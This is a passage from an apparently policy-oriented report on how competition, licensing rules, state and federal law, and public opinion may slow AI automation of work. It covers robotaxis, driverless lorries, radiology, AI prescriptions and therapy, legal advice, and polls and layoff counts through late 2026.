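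Competition does affect these jobs indirectly. When hospitals are expensive, employers who pay for their workers' health insurance have to charge more for their exports. Patients can fly abroad for an operation, and a pupil can learn from a foreign AI tutor at home. Skilled people might also leave if incomes multiplied elsewhere. But these pressures are weaker and slower than competition from cheap imported ore, and they leave a government room to keep some rules while dropping others.

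Some jobs could become less or more exposed to competition. Hospitals can send scans anywhere to be read, so only the law on who may sign a radiologist's report keeps that work local. Courts and legislatures can keep it there as long as the local hospital has to obey them.

### When firms compete to automate

Competition between firms in the same country may push them to automate more than they would like. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, start from the fact that workers are also customers. When a firm replaces a worker with AI, it keeps all the saved wages. The worker then spends less, but other firms bear most of the lost sales.

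In their model, N identical firms each choose what share α of their tasks to automate. Each automated task saves s, the difference between a worker's wage and the cost of the AI. It also removes spending of ℓ from the industry's customers, of which the firm itself feels only ℓ/N. Successive tasks get harder to automate at a rate k. A firm looking after its own profit automates

α = (s − ℓ/N)/k

but the firms would earn the most together at

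α = (s − ℓ)/k

Suppose a worker costs $50,000 and an AI that can do the job costs $15,000, so replacing the worker saves a firm $35,000 (s). If displaced workers recover 30% of their pay elsewhere, and workers spend half of their income on the industry's products, the industry loses $17,500 in sales for each worker replaced (ℓ). With seven firms and the value of k that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use for illustration, each firm automates 65% of its tasks, although all of them would earn higher profits at 35%. Every firm can foresee this and still does better by automating, whatever the others do. An agreement to hold back fails because each firm gains by breaking it. A monopolist would stop at 35% because it would bear the whole loss in sales itself.

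They then test some popular remedies. A universal basic income doesn't change how much firms choose to automate, because it adds the same amount to demand whatever they choose. Nor does a tax on profits, which takes the same share at any level of automation. Giving workers shares in their firms and retraining them both narrow the gap, but neither closes it within the usual range. A tax on each automated task does close it when set equal to the part of the lost spending that falls on other firms, which is $15,000 in the example.

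The result depends heavily on what happens to displaced workers. If they moved to better-paid jobs, automation would add to demand, firms would automate too little, and the right policy would be to subsidize automation. The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry and that AI cuts costs without raising output. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax both assumptions and report that the problem remains. The basic model also leaves out any central bank or government policy to hold total spending steady as people lose their jobs, which would remove much of the loss.

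If the model is roughly right, voluntary restraint by firms won't limit AI automation. A law might, because it would bind all firms at once, and it could even leave them better off. But the model doesn't include foreign firms. If only one country taxed automation, the tax would raise costs for its exporters but not for their foreign rivals, as the Great Lakes work rules did. The tax would be safest from foreign competition in services that can't be imported.

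### Havens that also protect jobs

By late 2026, no government had announced that it would let AI take over every kind of job. The governments most likely to do so are welcoming AI while also protecting employment.

American opponents of restriction mention China more than any other rival. China is pushing AI into its economy quickly. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) reports that more than 30% of Chinese manufacturers with yearly revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about $3 million) had adopted AI by the end of 2025. The guidelines, which the State Council's General Office released on 23 October 2026, set out 18 tasks, including a mechanism for assessing the risk that AI poses to jobs. Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* reports that they favour using AI first where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous,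 and call for managing the "scope, pace, and intensity" of its use in labour-intensive industries. They also encourage companies to warn staff before a large deployment.

Chinese courts have sided with workers displaced by AI, as Pak reports in *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026). Such rulings make it more expensive to replace people, but an employer can still install the software and stop hiring.

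It is unclear how much the guidelines will slow automation, because much of the language is encouragement and local officials who want growth may ignore it. Still, China's government evidently worries about mass unemployment even though it doesn't face competitive elections. If China does limit automation in the industries that employ the most people, other countries will face less pressure to drop their own restrictions in those industries.

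The Gulf states are closer to what Shulman has in mind. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates agreed with the United States to build a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. Nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners without a vote, and many have to leave if they lose their jobs, so the people AI would replace have little power to block it. Yet even the Emirates reserve some work for citizens, requiring private companies with 50 or more employees to raise the share of citizens in their skilled jobs by two percentage points a year, to 10% by the end of 2026. A rich state could keep a small number of citizens in comfortable jobs while machines replaced everyone else, and this would hardly slow its growth.

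Japan may have less reason to protect jobs than either, because its working-age population has been shrinking since the 1990s. In 2025 it passed an AI law that promotes the technology and contains no penalties. The European Union has moved some way in the same direction. Its AI Act sets strict requirements for systems that employers use to hire or manage people, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those requirements by up to 16 months, partly out of concern for European firms' competitiveness. Competition seems to have weakened local restrictions here, although the proposal was to delay safety and fairness rules, and no profession lost its reserved work.

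### Federal and state law in the United States

American states make most of the rules about who may do which job, and the federal government has spent more than a year trying to stop them from regulating AI. It argues that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies and help China.

Congress has so far refused to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on them from a budget bill, but by November Republicans were looking for another way to pass one, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). In December President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.

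An executive order can't repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center has made this point repeatedly, including in July 2026, when the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws. Legal pressure has still worked in one state. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a milder law based on giving people notice.

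The main AI bill in Congress has become less restrictive towards the states. A draft in June would have barred them for three years from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The later version, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new state duties on AI developers in only three areas: risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. In November one of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed letting states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect state laws to keep differing but think a federal standard is now possible.

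Very little of this dispute concerns jobs. The FRONTIER Act deals with the companies that build AI and leaves states free to regulate those who use it. Even if the act passed in its strictest form, a state could still require a person in the cab of a lorry or a licensed doctor to approve a diagnosis.

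## How existing rules limit AI in transport, medicine and law

AI can already drive a taxi, read a mammogram and draft a contract well enough for customers to pay for the result. In each field, laws or licensing bodies help determine whether it may do so without a person. The rules have kept driverless taxis out of New York and Boston. In medicine and law, they more often require a professional to check or sign the work, and cost and habit may slow the use of AI there as much as the rules do.

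### Robotaxis and their safety record

Robotaxis carry passengers without a driver. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had about 4,000 of them in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Stumpf (2026) in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. It had opened to the public in five metropolitan areas by the end of 2025 and, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, was in 14 cities by September 2026. In California alone it gave 1.53 million rides that month, 50% more than a year earlier, according to Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

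The best independent evidence on safety comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund. It studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Benzinga (2026) reports that Waymo's cars crashed more often than human drivers in Austin, where the company had barely started.

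Waymo reports that over 271 million miles to June 2026, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 3 instead of 58. That is too little driving to say much about deaths, since about 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles that Americans drive. The cars also keep to urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). They have made mistakes that a human driver would rarely repeat, such as passing stopped school buses. In 2026 Waymo kept its cars off motorways for more than two months.

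A city that switched to robotaxis might prevent fewer crashes than the 68% suggests, because the cars drive many miles without passengers. Hubbard reports that 48% of Waymo's California miles in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard. At the institute's crash rates, Waymo's 33.3 million miles would produce about 43 crashes. If the riders had driven themselves instead, their 17.3 million miles would have produced about 70, so the switch would prevent about 40% of them. For riders who would otherwise have called an Uber, which also drives around empty, the reduction would be closer to 68%.

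### Where robotaxis may run

American states mostly decide whether a car may carry passengers without a driver, and they have chosen very different rules.

| Place | Rule on robotaxis | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas and Florida | State law allows them and stops cities from banning them | Waymo serves seven cities, and Tesla launched its driverless Cybercab in six in September |
| California | Companies need permits from two state agencies | About 1.5 million Waymo rides a month, with approval to expand across 18 counties |
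| Minnesota | No specific law | Waymo tests with people at the wheel and has no customers |
| New York | A person must sit at the wheel during tests | No driverless service |
| Massachusetts | No law that clearly permits the service | The governor dropped a plan to legalise it |

In Minneapolis, supporters of restriction openly wanted to protect jobs. Their proposal would have required a "human monitor", paid at least the minimum wage, behind the wheel of every robotaxi from October 2027. MPR News' *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions* (2026) quotes the proposal's sponsors on safety, the livelihoods of Uber and Lyft drivers, and the loss of fare money to Silicon Valley. The council passed it, but the mayor vetoed it as a back-door ban. In October seven members voted to override the veto, two short of the nine needed, according to MPR News'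 *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026). They say they will try again.

Waymo also called the proposal a de facto ban, and a rough calculation supports that description. Bloomberg estimates that Waymo has more than 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles (reproduced in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). With about 51,000 rides a day in California, each car averages roughly one ride an hour. A monitor paid about $16 an hour, close to the Minneapolis minimum wage, would therefore add about $16 to the cost of each ride. The average Waymo fare in San Francisco was about $20 in 2025, according to Obi, a firm that compares taxi prices.

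New York shows that a company can cooperate with regulators and still achieve little without political support. Waymo won the city's first permit to test with a driver, filed ten reports and met transport officials more than 20 times. Governor Kathy Hochul then withdrew her support for a bill that would have let Waymo operate outside New York City (Khalifeh 2026, *Are Tesla’s Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?*). Tesla put its Cybercabs on the city's streets without a permit. The city counts Tesla's system as driver assistance because a person has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla can gain experience this way, but it still has to pay the driver.

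In Massachusetts the resistance came from a new union representing 70,000 app drivers. Its leaders and other labour groups met the state's economic development secretary, and the governor removed a provision legalising robotaxis from a bill meant to attract investment. Wilkins (2026), in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, credits the union with the change. The drivers couldn't veto the provision, but they were voters and they organised before the cars arrived, when there were no satisfied passengers to argue for keeping them.

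Robotaxis have spread faster where the law allows them. Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas in one week of October (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*), while New York and Boston still had no driverless rides. But even with demanding permits, California has more than half of Waymo's fleet, partly because the company started there early and the state has large, rich cities. Requiring a human driver is a stronger limit than a slow permit, which only delays a service, because it removes the reason to offer one.

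So far the bans have probably done little to reduce the number of robotaxis in the country. Waymo's whole fleet is about a twentieth of the number of Ubers and similar cars that Khalifeh reports for New York City alone. While cars are scarce, companies kept out of Boston can use theirs in cities like Tampa. Local bans will limit the total only once the cities that allow robotaxis have as many as their residents will use. The excluded markets, which include the country's largest, will then be worth much more to the companies.

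### The suspension of Cruise

California has also shown that a regulator can take robotaxis off the road quickly. In August 2023 the state let Waymo and Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. Firefighters complained that the cars blocked their engines, and protesters found they could immobilise one by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

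Three weeks later the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Dressel treats this as public retaliation against a technology that offered residents nothing. The department gave narrower reasons. It said that the cars were an "unreasonable risk to public safety" and that Cruise had misrepresented how safe they were. It also said the company had not at first shown officials the video of the dragging, a claim Cruise disputed. Waymo's cars stayed on the road, although residents had blocked them with cones too.

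General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. The regulator's suspension of Cruise permanently ended that firm's service but didn't stop the technology, and its surviving rival expanded. The suspension probably also protected people, since Cruise's software had failed to recognise that someone was under the car. Being able to suspend one company gave the regulator a much better option than approving or banning all robotaxis.

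### Driverless lorries

Lorries are at an earlier stage. The developer Aurora began regular driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in 2025, and some lorries in Texas now run with no backup driver, as Mogg (2026) reports in *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks*. By June 2026 Aurora had covered 440,000 autonomous miles, according to Paxton (2026) in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*. A long-haul driver covers about 100,000 miles a year, so Aurora's total equals only four or five years of one driver's work. Aurora has agreed to supply 500 lorries to one haulage company, and its manufacturing partner aims to reach a production rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026.

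Texas law has allowed driverless lorries since 2017, so the slow start there owes little to state regulation. Early in its driverless service, Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat because the lorries' manufacturer asked it to. A federal safety rule that was not written to keep out automation was also an obstacle, because it requires the driver of a stopped lorry to put out warning triangles. Regulators refused Aurora an exemption in December 2024 but allowed flashing lights on the cab instead of triangles in October 2025.

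California banned even tests of driverless vehicles over 10,000 pounds until 28 April 2026. The Teamsters union had twice got the legislature to pass a bill requiring a human in every heavy autonomous vehicle, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. After the ban ended, the union's California branch sued the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, describes the case as procedural. The union says the department failed to study the economic effects or properly weigh the danger to other road users. Days later, the state issued its first test permits to Aurora and a rival, Kodiak, and required both to use a safety driver.

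The union says driverless lorries could eventually put around 400,000 people out of work (Bonk, 2026, *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*). Even if that estimate is too high, it is large compared with a few hundred vehicles, which suggests the union is deliberately fighting early. Its position also affects other states, because a lorry carrying goods from the port of Los Angeles to Texas needs a human driver while it is in California. The owner has to keep a driver in the cab all the way or hand over the trailer near the state line. Handing it over preserves some driving jobs and reduces the saving from automation.

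### Why hospitals still employ radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Deena Mousa reported in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology that year. By then the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology.

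The agency cleared most of them to assist a doctor. A company that wants its software to diagnose alone needs stronger evidence, because no doctor will catch its mistakes. A 1992 federal law and its regulations require a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram.

Payment and liability rules also favour having physicians read scans. Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, pays a fee for a physician's reading of a scan, and a hospital that let software read it alone would generally lose the fee. If a radiologist misses a tumour, the patient can sue the radiologist, whose insurer pays, but if software misses it, the hospital or the developer may have to pay. Mousa notes that some malpractice policies exclude diagnoses made by AI.

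One type of AI overcame all these obstacles and still spread slowly. In 2018 the agency authorised a system that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic damage and gives a result without a specialist. Its developer accepted liability for the system's errors, and Medicare set up a way to pay for the test in 2021. Yet *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu et al., 2023) found only about 15,000 claims for it by mid-2023 in a large sample of insurance records. More than 30 million Americans have diabetes, and doctors advise most of them to have their eyes checked every year or two. Clinics had to buy a camera, train staff and fit the test into an ordinary appointment.

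Radiologists also do more than read scans. In a study Mousa cites, they spent 36% of their time reading scans and the rest on work such as talking to patients and other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. If AI did all the reading and nothing else changed, hospitals would need about a third fewer radiologists. If cheaper readings led doctors to order more scans, hospitals might not need fewer.

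### The Swedish mammography trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. A randomised trial of about 106,000 women there tested whether AI could take over some of this work. Software gave each scan a risk score. One radiologist read the scans with lower scores, and two read those with the highest, with the AI's marks to help them. Gommers and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that this approach detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for two radiologists without AI, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common, though that difference could be due to chance. Earlier results from the trial showed a 44% cut in reading workload.

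Every scan still had at least one human reader, which explains the size of the saving. If a tenth of the scans get two readers and the rest get one, the average is 1.1 readings per scan instead of 2, a cut of 45%. If nobody read the low-risk scans, the cut would be 90%. The trial didn't test whether that would be safe, but the difference between the two figures shows roughly how much work depends on requiring a doctor to look at each image. The United States has less to gain from the Swedish method because one radiologist usually reads each mammogram there. Under the federal rule, AI can make that radiologist faster or more accurate, but a radiologist must still read every mammogram.

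Experience with an older technology is a good reason for caution. In 2002 Medicare began paying extra for software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, and by 2010 American clinics used it on about three-quarters of mammograms. A 2007 study of 43 clinics had already found that the software led to more biopsies without detecting significantly more cancer, so payment rules had sped up the adoption of software that hardly helped. Today's software is far better, but it took a trial as large as the Swedish one to show this.

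### AI that renews prescriptions or offers therapy

In a 2023 interview, the economist Michael Webb asked whether it would be legal within ten years for a language model to prescribe a drug that a patient could collect from a pharmacy. He thought the technology was nearly good enough already and that medical associations would resist. He added that "you can always pass a bill to say no" however fast AI improves (80,000 Hours' *Michael Webb on whether AI will soon cause job loss, lower incomes*).

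In January 2026, Utah began a trial in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, at $4 per renewal, without a doctor approving each one. The trial excludes addictive painkillers and drugs for attention disorders. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system acts alone. The legislature didn't have to rewrite Utah's medical licensing law, because a state office can suspend ordinary rules for companies that agree to supervision. Doctronic also bought malpractice insurance for the AI.

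The American Medical Association warned that leaving physicians out puts patients at risk. Renewing a prescription is among the safest tasks to automate, because a doctor has already chosen the drug and the patient has been taking it. Even so, side effects or a new condition can make an old prescription dangerous. A patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets while waiting for an appointment is also in danger. The trial should produce evidence on both risks. A bill introduced in Congress in January 2025 would go much further by letting AI qualify as a prescriber where a state authorises it and federal regulators have approved the system.

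Other states have barred AI from work it was starting to do. In August 2025, Illinois passed a law that forbids anyone to provide therapy through AI, with fines of up to $10,000 for each violation. Licensed therapists may use AI for paperwork and, with some conditions, for support such as analysing notes, but they must make treatment decisions and talk to clients themselves. The Illinois branch of the National Association of Social Workers supported the law. The developers of Ash, a therapy app, responded to it by blocking users in the state. Nevada passed similar restrictions the same year.

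It is unclear whether patients gain from the Illinois law. In a 2025 Dartmouth trial with 210 participants, people with depression who used a purpose-built chatbot called Therabot reported a 51% average fall in symptoms, much more than those on a waiting list. But researchers monitored the conversations, and a waiting list is an easy comparison to beat. Families have also sued chatbot companies over suicides. The law applies to products sold as therapy and seems mostly not to cover general-purpose chatbots, so someone who can't open Ash can still describe the same problems to ChatGPT, which its developer did not build or test as a treatment.

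### Who may give legal advice

Every American state forbids people without a law licence to practise law, and many make it a crime. States define the practice of law broadly and vaguely. Publishing a blank will with instructions is generally legal, but telling a particular person which clauses to put in it may not be. An AI model that answers a question about someone's own lease is doing something close to giving that kind of individual advice.

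Bar associations and prosecutors enforce the rules unevenly, so a threat can be enough to stop a company. In January 2023 the founder of DoNotPay, which sold what it called a robot lawyer, planned to use AI to feed arguments to a defendant in traffic court through an earpiece. He gave up the plan after state bar officials warned that he could face prosecution. The Federal Trade Commission later required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 over its claims, because it had never tested whether its product worked as well as a human lawyer.

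Legislators have overruled the legal profession before. In January 1999 a federal court in Texas banned *Quicken Family Lawyer*, a program that helped customers write wills and contracts, as unauthorised practice of law. Within months the Texas legislature changed the law to allow such software if it clearly stated that it was no substitute for a lawyer. Customers already used and liked the product, and the change cost the state nothing. A repeal this fast is the best case for Shulman's argument, though the gain at stake was tiny.

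More recent reforms have mostly loosened the rules on who may own a law firm. Since 2021 Arizona has let people who aren't lawyers own one, and in 2025 it licensed a firm owned by the accounting company KPMG. Since 2020 Utah has let companies try new kinds of legal service under supervision, including some provided without lawyers. Outside ownership makes it easier to raise money for a firm built around AI, which could put pressure on competitors that are slower to adopt it. An Arizona firm still needs lawyers to take responsibility for its legal work, and its Arizona licence doesn't let it practise everywhere else.

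Efforts to let more people give legal advice have met more resistance. Upsolve, a charity, wanted to train volunteers without law degrees to help poor New Yorkers answer debt-collection lawsuits. In 2022 a judge ruled on free speech grounds that the state couldn't stop it, but an appeals court set that ruling aside in September 2025 because the judge had applied too strict a test to the state's rules. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or too little with 92% of their serious civil legal problems, so most of those who turn to a chatbot would otherwise have no lawyer.

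Some proposals would tighten the rules for chatbots. A New York bill, S7263, would let users sue the owner of a chatbot that gave substantive advice that only a licensed professional may give in law, medicine and several other fields, even if the chatbot had warned them that they were talking to a machine. In March 2026 the American arm of the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI, arguing that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence when it helped a woman try to reopen a case she had already settled. The insurer says it had to pay lawyers to answer a stream of baseless filings. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan warn about this burden on the opposing side, but requiring a licence for the chatbot is a crude way to reduce it.

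England reserves much less legal work for lawyers than the United States does. Only six activities need authorisation, including conducting litigation and preparing certain property documents, and anyone may give legal advice for money. In May 2025 the solicitors' regulator authorised Garfield AI, a firm that uses AI to pursue unpaid debts of up to £10,000 and charges as little as £2 for a letter. Human solicitors remain accountable for its work, and the client approves each step. Yet the number of practising solicitors in England and Wales has kept rising. Freedom to give advice has not by itself led to much automation, though this may change, since AI able to do much of a solicitor's work is recent. American licensing rules may therefore explain less of the delay than Andreessen supposes.

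### How much work needs a licence

About a fifth of employed Americans say they hold an occupational licence, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. An earlier survey by the economists Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger, published in 2013, found that 29% had jobs that required one. The figures differ partly because the surveys worded their questions differently. In the 1950s about 5% of workers were licensed. Licensed workers are concentrated in health care, education and law, but they also include electricians, estate agents and hairdressers.

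A licence to practise doesn't reserve every task in a job for the licence holder, since a lawyer can sign a brief that AI drafted. If between a fifth and a quarter of workers need a licence, and the law reserves between a third and two-thirds of their working time, then licensing reserves about 7% to 17% of all work. This is only a rough guide, because nobody has measured the reserved share of working time well. It also leaves out rules that keep unlicensed people in work, such as the Minneapolis proposal for monitors.

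Licensed jobs matter more to the spread of AI than their share of employment suggests. Webb found that exposure to AI rises with pay and peaks at about the 88th percentile of earnings, in jobs such as law and accountancy, whereas robots mostly threatened low-paid work. Many of the most exposed jobs are also the most heavily regulated, and Webb writes that the people in them "can pull up the drawbridge". The croppers and farm labourers who fought earlier machines had no professional body to decide who could do their work.

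These rules don't stop customers from turning to AI themselves, however. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health. Its usage policy forbids tailored legal or medical advice without a licensed professional involved, but the company can't know whether a user will show the answer to a doctor. Surveys of firms don't capture this use, and employment figures don't reflect it unless people start making fewer appointments.

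People can do more without a professional in law than in medicine. Americans have a right to represent themselves in most courts, so a tenant can ask a chatbot to draft a defence against eviction and file it without a lawyer seeing it. A patient can get a plausible diagnosis from a chatbot, but a pharmacist still won't hand over antibiotics without a prescription. Even if patients consult chatbots instead of doctors, medical associations can keep control of drugs, scans and operations, which account for most of the money in medicine.

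## How strong the public and organised opposition to AI automation is

Polls and new laws are better evidence than licensing laws of how much people now oppose AI automation, because most licensing laws are older than today's AI. The evidence is mixed. Most Americans want the government to protect workers from AI, and in 2026 California's unions won several laws on the subject. But many people also tell researchers they would let machines do most jobs if the machines were good and cheap enough.

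### Whether better AI would win people over

For a working paper from October 2025, Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. They wanted to know whether people object to AI doing a job because it would do the job badly or because they think it is wrong. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, participants rated each occupation twice, first for AI as it was and then for an imagined AI that did the job better than people and cost less. They supported automating 30% of occupations with the existing AI and 58% with the imagined one.

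The public rejected automation of 12% of occupations on principle, however good the AI, according to the abstract reproduced in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026). For a further 30% or so, people didn't support automation even by better, cheaper AI, but didn't rule it out on principle. On a 1-to-7 scale of moral repugnance, AI clergy scored 5.91, AI childcare workers 5.86 and AI marriage and family therapists 5.64. Administrative law judges and athletes also scored above 5.5, while file clerks scored 2.17.

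These shares are of occupations, not workers, so marriage therapists count as much as cashiers. The scores for single occupations are also rough, because the survey's 23,570 ratings come to about 25 for each occupation. That is enough to separate clergy from file clerks but not to rank clergy against childcare workers.

A bigger problem is that respondents were judging hypothetical cases, and mostly other people's jobs. Each person rated ten occupations. If these were assigned at random, only about 25 of the 2,357 participants would have rated their own. Participants also had to assume that the AI was better and cheaper. In real life, a patient would have to be persuaded of that, and a therapist who stood to lose a living might dispute it for years. Someone who would let AI replace file clerks might still object to it replacing clerks, drivers and accountants in the same decade.

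Friis and Riley also found that the occupations people want to protect tend to pay more and employ more white people and women. They warn that public resistance could widen economic and racial inequality, though it might narrow the gap between men and women. Well-paid workers are also more likely to have a professional body that can use public sympathy to get a law passed.

### Workers' fears for their own jobs

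Workers are fairly relaxed about automating parts of their own jobs. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers about the tasks they do, and they favoured automating 46% of those tasks. The most common reason, making up 69% of the answers, was to free time for more valuable work. But people who are glad to hand over a task such as expense reports expect to keep the rest of the job, so their answers don't show how they would feel about AI that could do all of it.

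Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues found that fear of job loss rises with the hours a worker spends using AI each week. This fear is concentrated among people who use AI for the core of their work, such as programming, rather than for drafting text. They conclude that workers learn how well AI could replace them by using it, long before anyone loses a job. Occupation may explain part of the pattern, since programmers use AI heavily and also have more reason to worry than most.

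If Hartley and colleagues are right, better AI would reduce customers' objections to its mistakes but increase opposition from workers, who would see that it had become reliable enough to replace them. The trend in Gallup's polling fits this, although the change is small. In its February 2026 survey of 23,717 employed adults, described in the news story *‘I don’t need help’*, 18% thought new technology was at least somewhat likely to eliminate their job within five years, up from 15% a year earlier, when AI was much less capable.

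*What is Work For?* (2026) reports that 40% of white-collar workers worry about AI replacing them, compared with 29% of manual and service workers, whereas earlier machines mostly threatened manual workers. The British and American workers in the study also expected AI to be worse for society than for themselves, so many may support restrictions without feeling personally threatened.

None of these surveys followed people who had lost a job to AI. The political scientist Yotam Margalit did a similar study of the recession that began in 2007, surveying the same Americans several times up to 2011. Those who lost a job became much more supportive of welfare spending, especially Republicans, but most of the change faded once they found work again. He asked about welfare, not about banning machines, so workers displaced by AI might demand money more than a ban. His result also suggests that their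 anger would last much longer if they could not find other jobs.

### A worried public without a party

Polls on AI policy are lopsided. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September survey of 2,140 American adults by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research centre. The survey found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and only 8% too slowly. Most Democrats (76%) and most Republicans (54%) said it was developing too quickly.

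*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans called protecting workers an extremely or very important aim for government policy on AI. Only about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. This is some evidence against the view that fear of foreign rivals will force governments to allow automation. Voters don't yet seem to feel that fear strongly, though that could change if a rival were visibly getting rich or pulling ahead militarily.

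The poll's respondents could call every aim important without having to give anything up. Someone who wants workers protected may still refuse to pay more for hospital care or a taxi. The opposition also has no obvious party to represent it. Labow reports that 23% trust the Democrats more on AI and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trust neither party to do a good job.

One popular figure overstates how many employees resist AI at work. Fortune (2026) reports a survey in which 29% of employees, and 44% of the youngest, admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. Writer, one of the two firms behind the survey, sells AI to companies. The survey counts refusing to use the company's tools and deliberately producing poor work as sabotage. It also counts using AI tools that the employer hasn't approved, which breaks the rules but is hardly resistance to automation.

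### Job cuts that employers blame on AI

Much of the political argument relies on a monthly count of the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off staff find new work, compiles the count. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 75,321 cuts for November 2026, 71% more than in October. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 of them. From January to November they blamed it for 142,393, or 21% of all announced cuts, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN (2026), which reproduces Challenger's figures.

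That is 2.6 times the number for the same months of 2025. The share rose even faster, from about 5%, because employers announced far fewer cuts for other reasons. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) reports that total cuts fell 41%.

Employers announced 142,393 job cuts blamed on AI over 11 months. On average, that is less than 1% of the roughly 1.7 million layoffs and dismissals in an ordinary month. Announced cuts can also take years to carry out. The consumer goods maker Procter & Gamble, for instance, plans to use automation to cut its supply-chain staff by 20% to 30% by 2030. A few plans of that size can change the monthly figure sharply, and November's AI count was more than 16 times October's.

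The reasons employers give for job cuts are less reliable than the number of cuts. An employer that hired too many people, or whose sales are falling, may prefer to tell investors that AI is making it more efficient. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) notes that wider labour data don't support employers' explanations. Brookings reviewed recent research and concluded that the evidence on AI's present effect on jobs is inconclusive, and that it is premature to claim AI is harming particular groups.

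Challenger's count could also be too low, because a company that stops hiring junior analysts when AI does their work announces no job cuts. But the count matters politically even if it is wrong, because voters and legislators hear the total and rarely the doubts about it. Employers who blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway therefore strengthen the case for regulating it. More industries are also attributing cuts to AI. In November, insurers and makers of consumer products did so as well as technology firms.

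### California's laws of 2026

California's unions have won more laws addressing this worry than unions in any other state. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a group of AI bills on 30 September 2026, after signing others in the preceding months. Some of these laws regulate how employers use AI on their staff, while others limit automation more directly by reserving work for people.

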